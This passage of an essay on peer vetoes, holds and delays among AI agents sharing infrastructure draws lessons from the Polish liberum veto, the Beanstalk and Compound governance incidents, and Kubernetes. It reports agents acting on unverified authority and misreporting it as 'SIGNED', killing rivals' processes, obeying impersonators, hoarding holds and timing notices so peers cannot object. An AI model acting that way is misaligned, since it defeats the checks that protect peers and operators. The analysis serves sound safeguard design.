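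The weak point was the agents' own diligence. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that considered verifying a signature, noted that the message looked as if an agent called FreshX had signed it, and ran the script without checking. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. A forged signature would have worked just as well on this agent, and may even have made it less careful than an unsigned message would have.

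A valid signature showed only that two messages came from the holder of the same key. Nothing tied the key to a particular agent, so whoever first posted a key under a name could claim that name. The signature also did not show that the sender had any right to stop or approve an action. Shapira and colleagues draw the same distinction between displayed identity and verified authority. In their study, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and in one documented case somebody impersonated an owner.

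An operator can avoid most of these problems by giving each agent a key when it starts and keeping a list of what each key may do. The queue would check every signature itself and reject a veto from an agent without the right to cancel. Each signed message should include the hash of the action it concerns, so that nobody can reuse an old approval or veto on a new action. The operator should keep the keys outside the agents' containers, because an agent that creates its own key might lose it in a reset and be unable to lift its own hold.

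This works when one organisation runs all the agents. When agents from several organisations share a server, each organisation has to trust keys that another has issued. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that such controls depend on.

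## How vetoes and delays are abused or stall useful work

Software that enforces every veto also enforces those cast in bad faith. A peer may object for its own gain, and an agent may announce an action in a way that gives its peers little chance to object. Work can also stall when every agent is honest, for instance when one places a hold and then crashes. An operator often can't tell from outside which of these has happened, but the problems need different remedies. A time limit frees an object from a crashed agent's hold, but an agent that is hoarding the object will renew its hold.

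### Vetoes cast for gain

Suppose that in the build-cache example, B's build has finished reading from the cache, but B objects to the deletion anyway. Without the deletion, A has to spend an hour looking for disk space elsewhere, so B can offer to withdraw its veto if A does some work for it. A gains from any deal that takes it less than an hour. But if ten peers hold a veto and each demands ten minutes of work, A would have to spend 100 minutes to save 60, so it will give up on the deletion even though deleting the cache would have harmed nobody.

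Holds encourage hoarding because the holder usually loses nothing by keeping one. B might keep a hold on the cache all day to avoid a slow build in the evening, while A's job fails. An agent can also use vetoes to stop a rival from working. In Anthropic's backend experiment, agents with conflicting instructions killed each other's processes. With a binding veto, each could have blocked every deployment by the others without writing any malicious code, and its objections would have looked like ordinary caution.

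Where a single veto can stop an action, an outsider that wants it stopped needs to win over only one peer. If each of 40 peers has a 2% chance of being hostile or willing to trade its veto for a favour, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them is. None of the Hugging Face episodes described earlier shows such a trade.

### One deputy's veto in the Polish parliament

In the Seym, the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, any deputy could use the liberum veto ("free veto") to end a session and annul all the laws it had agreed on. A deputy first broke off a session this way in 1652, and the veto lasted until the constitution of 1791.

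*Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research* (Czapliński, 1970) counts 69 sessions from 1572 to 1652, of which 11 (16%) passed no laws. From 1573 to 1763 the Seym met about 150 times, and 53 sessions passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. These counts imply that roughly half of the sessions after 1652 failed. In the thirty years around the reign of Augustus III, who died in 1763, only one session passed any laws.

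Historians disagree about the cause. The traditional explanation is that Polish nobles were too attached to unanimity. The 2012 dissertation *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* argues instead that citizens first used the veto to defend republican liberty against a king who wanted to strengthen the monarchy illegally, and that their opponents then copied it for selfish ends. Other historians emphasise that Russia, Prussia and other powers bribed deputies to keep Poland weak.

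Historians also disagree about when the decline began. Konstanty Grzybowski, whose work Czapliński reviews, put the turning point at 1572, when the last king who knew how to manage the Seym died. Czapliński doubts this because only 5 of the 37 sessions under a later king, Sigismund III, broke off. If Czapliński is right, the Seym worked reasonably well for another 80 years even though most of its members already believed in unanimity.

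The veto was harmful partly because all the laws of one session formed a unit in theory, so an objection to one annulled the rest. Czapliński found that earlier sessions often ignored this principle and crossed out only the disputed law. The session of 1611 dropped every law that somebody opposed and still passed 140. Czapliński argues that the veto would have done much less harm if this custom had lasted.

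If agent B vetoes agent A's plan to delete a cache, the veto should stop only that deletion. If A announces ten clean-up steps as one package, one objection can block all ten, so A should announce them separately unless they depend on each other.

### Notices that escape objection

An agent that wants to avoid a veto can set a window that is too short, like the 40 seconds in the Hugging Face incident, or open it when its peers are busy. It can also bury the notice among trivial ones. If A posts its deletion notice among 499 trivial ones and each peer reads 50 messages per visit, a peer has a one in ten chance of reading it. With the six peers from the earlier example, objections would arrive at a tenth of the previous rate, and a ten-minute wait would catch 26% of harmful actions instead of 95%.

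Vague descriptions are harder to detect, because the notice is there for everyone to read. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides some evidence of how well vague descriptions work. In its simulation, five agents shared a fishery. They wrote laws as short programs, previewed each law's effects, and passed laws by majority vote.

In a separate test, Rehm asked eight language models to vote on different versions of a law, taken from these runs, that could expel a member of the group. When the expulsion took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would take effect only in a later round, the preview did not show it, and 55% were in favour.

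Even with only a one-sentence summary of the law, two-thirds of the models mentioned the expulsion when they gave their reasons, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the deferred version. Showing them the full code lowered approval of both versions but did not close the gap between them. Adding a sentence that named the future victim lowered approval of the deferred version from 55% to 33%. This mainly affected voters who learned that they were the victim. Their support fell by 39 percentage points, while support for expelling a peer fell by about 5.

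These were votes on laws rather than vetoes of actions, but they suggest that a notice should list an action's effects and name the peers it affects. For example, C is unlikely to react if A announces that it will free some disk space tonight, but has a clear reason to object if A announces that it will delete a library registered to C.

### The theft from Beanstalk

In April 2022 a thief combined a misleading notice with a badly placed delay. Beanstalk was a financial system on Ethereum that issued its own currency, and people who deposited money in it could vote on changes to its software. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes two routes for such changes. An ordinary proposal had to complete its full voting period. An emergency route was open to any proposal that was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes. The attack used the emergency route:

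1. On April 16, the attacker deposited enough money to gain the right to make proposals. One proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine but hid what its code would do, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023).
2. The attacker waited until the 24 hours were over.
3. On April 17, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction or the whole transaction is void.
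4. The borrowed money brought the attacker about 80% of the votes, as *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) recounts. The same transaction then approved the proposal, emptied the system and repaid the loan.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks of this kind, puts the damage from the Beanstalk attack at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Beanstalk's developers had not known of the weakness, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022).

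The wait came before the vote, which was a more serious fault than its length. For 24 hours, the other voters saw a proposal that seemed harmless and had no majority behind it. A longer wait might have helped somebody discover what the proposal really did, but the majority then appeared and acted within one transaction, so nobody could respond to it.

Maker, another financial system on Ethereum, had dealt with the same threat two years earlier with a delay of the same length. In February 2020 it received a warning that flash loans made it easier to seize control of its votes, and three days later it announced a 24-hour delay, as *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports. Because the delay falls between the vote and the change, an attacker can't repay a flash loan with stolen money, and other users have a day to react to a suspicious result.

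If an action on shared infrastructure needs approval, its grace period should begin only once the approval is complete. Otherwise, an agent could announce a deletion, wait while nobody takes the plan seriously, and collect the approvals just before the grace period ends. A timelock queue prevents this only if its clock starts after the last approval.

### Holds that outlive their purpose

Many stalls involve no bad faith. An agent may forget its hold after a reset, or crash before lifting it. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, a sensible protection can turn into a permanent veto.

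In Kubernetes, an application's owner can set a disruption budget, which limits how many copies of the application may be down at once because of voluntary disruptions, such as planned maintenance. Before maintenance, an operator drains a machine by removing the programs on it, and each removal must fit within the budget. If the budget allows no removals, the drain "never completes", according to Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application*, and Kubernetes permits this. Even then, the application isn't completely safe, because a budget can't stop a machine from failing.

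An owner can easily set such a budget by accident. In an exercise in iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, an application runs two copies and its owner requires that two be available at all times. Kubernetes then rejects every removal and upgrade tools retry indefinitely, so one team's budget can block upgrades for every team that uses the machines. The owner can fix this by tolerating one missing copy or by running a third.

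A broken program can also block maintenance. According to Agent Zone's anonymous guide *PodDisruptionBudgets Deep Dive*, disruption budgets by default protect a program that keeps crashing just as they protect a healthy one. The operator then can't remove the broken program or upgrade the machine it runs on. A newer setting lets operators remove unhealthy copies regardless of the budget.

Operators can limit the wait with a timeout, but they have to choose what happens when it expires. The standard drain command accepts a time limit, after which it stops and leaves the remaining programs running. The operator learns that something is wrong, but the machine is still not free. Google's hosted version of Kubernetes respects a budget for up to an hour during an upgrade and then removes the programs anyway. This guarantees that the upgrade goes ahead, but even a database that needs its budget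 is protected for only an hour.

### Agents that wait for each other

Two agents can both follow the rules and still block each other indefinitely. Suppose agent A plans to delete a cache, agent B vetoes the deletion until its build has ended, and A accepts this. The disk then fills up, and B's build pauses until there is more space. Deleting the cache would free that space, but A is waiting for the build to end.

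*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents that checks for circular waits, which would never end. Before an agent starts waiting for a required reply, the system checks that the other agent can answer without first needing the waiting agent's work.

Waits in AutoSwarm can also have a time limit. When a wait expires, the agent may continue with a note of what is missing, or the software may pass the unanswered question to the agent's supervisor, another AI agent. The supervisor can ask for clarification, reassign the work or drop an outdated requirement. An expired wait never counts as acceptance of the missing result, so dependent work can't proceed as if that result had arrived.

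The check can find only the dependencies the software has recorded. In the build-cache example, B is waiting for disk space, not for a reply from A, so a check that looked only at requests between agents would miss the circular dependency. The software would also have to record that the build needs space and that A's deletion would free it. A time limit would work without that record but would reveal the problem only when the limit expired.

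Li and colleagues did not test how much the check or the time limits help, but their experiments suggest that coordination can do more harm than good. On 117 planning problems in a simulation of Minecraft, groups that held three rounds of discussion and then voted succeeded 39% of the time. Agents working in parallel without exchanging messages succeeded 70% of the time, a single agent 61%, and AutoSwarm 74%.

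Those success rates are for whole tasks, so they don't show how many harmless actions the agents blocked or how much work they lost by waiting. Rehm's results don't show this either, and the published account of the Hugging Face incident doesn't give the number of vetoes. The 5% chance of a mistaken objection in the earlier calculations is therefore an assumption, and an operator would have to measure the real rate on its own system.

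### A delay that held up a repair

On September 29, 2021, the lending system Compound changed the software that pays its users rewards in a token called COMP. According to Compound (2021), the change had received 729,781 votes in favour and none against. It contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than they were owed. The vote and the waiting period had failed to reveal the error, and they now delayed its correction.

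Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound had adopted this process so that nobody could rush malicious code through. The process also meant that any repair would take at least seven days. In The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that built Compound, says that nobody could switch off the payments in the meantime.

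When The Block published its report, users had already claimed as much as 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million. CoinMarketCap reported that losses had grown to 354,000 COMP by October 3, of which users had returned 117,000. The repair took effect on October 8. Compound later counted 163,000 COMP returned and about 200,000 still held by users. If somebody had been able to pause the payments when The Block's report came out, users would have claimed about 195,000 COMP less, over half of the total.

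But the delay also stopped a faulty repair. Within hours of the discovery, one member proposed temporarily switching off all COMP rewards. The proposal passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its proposer cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken several outside programs that relied on collecting COMP. The repair that took effect two days later avoided this problem. Switching off rewards immediately would have kept more COMP in the system but harmed those programs, and Compound's account does not estimate how much they would have lost.

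### Holds that expire

An expiry time can end the hold of an agent that is still working but too busy to renew it. Suppose C must renew its hold itself and checks its messages at random times, once an hour on average. A ten-minute hold would expire before C's next check 85% of the time. A four-hour hold would expire too early less than 2% of the time, but if C crashed halfway through, A would wait another two hours needlessly.

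Software could renew the hold for as long as C is running. The hold would then expire if C crashed, but not if C forgot about it, so C should still have to confirm periodically that it needs the object. This would not stop an agent that hoards objects, because it could confirm every time.

The right to object can also expire. After the theft, Beanstalk gave control of its software to a group of keyholders, and a change needs signatures from five of them. Under Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022), signers lose their role if they perform none of their duties for two months or two votes, whichever comes first. Otherwise, changes could stall once fewer than five signers were active. For agents, the limit would have to depend on how often they use the shared resource. C may need its library only once a month, so it would lose its veto under a rule that removed peers after a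 week of inactivity.

### Vetoes that need a reason

Apache counts a veto on a code change only if the objector gives a technical reason. Beanstalk similarly requires a signer who finds that the code does not match its description to publish an explanation. The group then holds back the change and works with the proposer to fix it. Signers may not block a change merely because they dislike it.

If B gives a reason for its veto, such as a running build, A also knows when to try again. If the reason is wrong, A can say so and ask B to withdraw the veto.

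The requirement also prevents some justified objections, because a peer may sense a problem without being able to name it. Suppose it lowers each peer's chance of objecting to a harmless action from 5% to 2%, and to a harmful one from 50% to 40%. With ten peers, any one of whom can veto an action, the group would block 18% of harmless actions instead of 40%, and would still stop over 99% of harmful ones. This is a good trade-off for a group of that size. But if only one peer is in a position to notice the harm, the chance of stopping it falls from 50% to 40%.

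Requiring a reason for a veto deters bad faith less among agents than among people. A volunteer at Apache has to spend time writing an argument and defend it to colleagues, while a language model can write a plausible technical objection in seconds. Somebody therefore has to check the reasons. Software can easily check whether an agent has a build running, but not whether a deletion "might cause instability".

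Beanstalk lets the other signers overrule an objector they judge to be "rogue", meaning someone who is trying to suppress the change. Signers who vote against the outcome of a public vote can lose their role immediately. These powers can also be abused, since a group can call any inconvenient objector rogue.

Rehm's experiment suggests that procedural rules can restrain agents from expelling a peer. In some ballots, the models read that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law they were voting on met none of these conditions. Votes to remove a peer fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when the models read that the removed agent would not survive. The procedural rule had an effect in all eight models, though none of them is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

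This restraint would also protect a peer that abuses its veto. Its victims may not have kept evidence, and a rule that requires a prior warning allows it at least one more false veto. A peer that has merely crashed has no violations to document, so operators should handle inactivity under a separate rule.

### A limited number of vetoes

If each peer had only a few vetoes, it would have to save them for serious cases, and each obstruction would use one up. But honest peers would run out too. With the error rates used earlier, a peer that reads 100 announcements objects to about seven (2.5 of the 5 harmful ones and 4.75 of the 95 harmless ones). If it may veto only five times per 100 announcements, it will typically have no vetoes left after about 70 and can't stop anything in the last 30.

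If each agent has only five vetoes, agent A could use up agent B's by announcing five deletions that B is certain to veto, and then announce a sixth that A actually wants. The operator could give back vetoes that turn out to be justified, but somebody would have to decide which ones were. A limit per agent also favours whoever runs the most agents, because each new copy gets its own vetoes. Limits per user or per company would avoid this, provided the operator knows which agents belong to whom.

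### Override by majority

A majority vote can override a peer's selfish veto, but it can just as easily override the only peer that knows the action would cause harm. In the build-cache example, A needs the disk space and B has no use for C's library, so they could outvote C two to one.

Majorities can also be manipulated. Czapliński thinks the Polish nobles' reliance on the liberum veto to protect their freedoms was less absurd than it looks. The king could almost always win a majority of deputies by offering estates, money and honorary offices. The Beanstalk thief borrowed a majority for a single transaction. On a shared server, a company could create a majority by starting more copies of its agent. In the Hugging Face incident, more than 90% of the active agents joined the attack, so a majority rule would have let them override any objector.

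Since the theft, Beanstalk has counted only the voting rights that people held when a proposal was made public. An operator could similarly count only the peers that had registered a use of the object before the announcement. This would exclude copies started for the vote, but also any peer that began to depend on the object during the wait.

Removing the vote may not help much. In the version of Rehm's fishery that could not feed all five agents, the agents drafted laws that would have reduced the group to a size the lake could support, but voted down nearly all of them. Only one of 40 groups lasted the full twelve rounds without an agent starving. When one agent could enact laws alone, 6 of 40 groups did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving the group a shared reserve at the start, the equivalent of a larger disk on a crowded server, raised the number to 11, mostly without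 any expulsions.

### Escalation to a human

A human can weigh interests that the agents ignore, but has limited time. In the earlier calculation, a one-veto rule among ten peers blocked about 43 of 100 announced actions. At ten minutes per dispute, a person would need more than seven hours to settle them all. If only actions with at least two vetoes reached the person, about 13 disputes would remain, and settling them would take a little over two hours. Escalation therefore works better as a second step, after A and B have tried to settle the matter themselves.

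People in large organisations have run into the same bottleneck. Until the early 1990s, any department head at IBM could object to a company-wide strategy, and the dispute went up to the next level of management, where it often took months to settle.

The rule must also determine what happens to the object while the human decides. Freezing it is usually the safest choice for data that nobody can replace. But a peer that only wants to slow down a rival can then do so by objecting, even if the human rules against it an hour later. The human could penalize the objector for the delay, for instance by giving the rival's job priority afterwards, although this would also discourage honest but unsure peers from objecting.

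### A narrow emergency exception

If an emergency rule permits only actions that limit damage and are easy to reverse, such as a pause, it can provide the quick way to stop things that Compound lacked without allowing every kind of change to be made quickly, as Beanstalk did.

Beanstalk's later rules partly achieve this. In a severe emergency, the signers pause the system without waiting for a public vote. For a minor problem, they may install a small repair. In both cases they must soon report which powers they used, why, and what the community has to decide next. Beanstalk also kept a fast route for proposals that have two-thirds of the votes after 24 hours, but such a change now needs the signers to carry it out, and they may refuse if somebody gained the votes through a flash loan.

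On the shared server, an exception for a nearly full disk might let A suspend the jobs writing the most data or move the cache to slower storage, but it should not let A delete the cache. A could fill the disk itself and then declare an emergency, so the exception must not let an agent do what its peers have just vetoed.

A pause can itself do harm. A pause at Compound would have stopped outside programs from working, and a hostile peer could pause repeatedly to shut down everybody's work. A pause by an agent should therefore end after a short time unless a human extends it. Pauses also help only against losses that build up slowly. Compound lost its tokens over several days, but the thief emptied Beanstalk in one transaction. To prevent that, somebody would have had to realize during the preceding 24 hours that the supposed donation was an attack.
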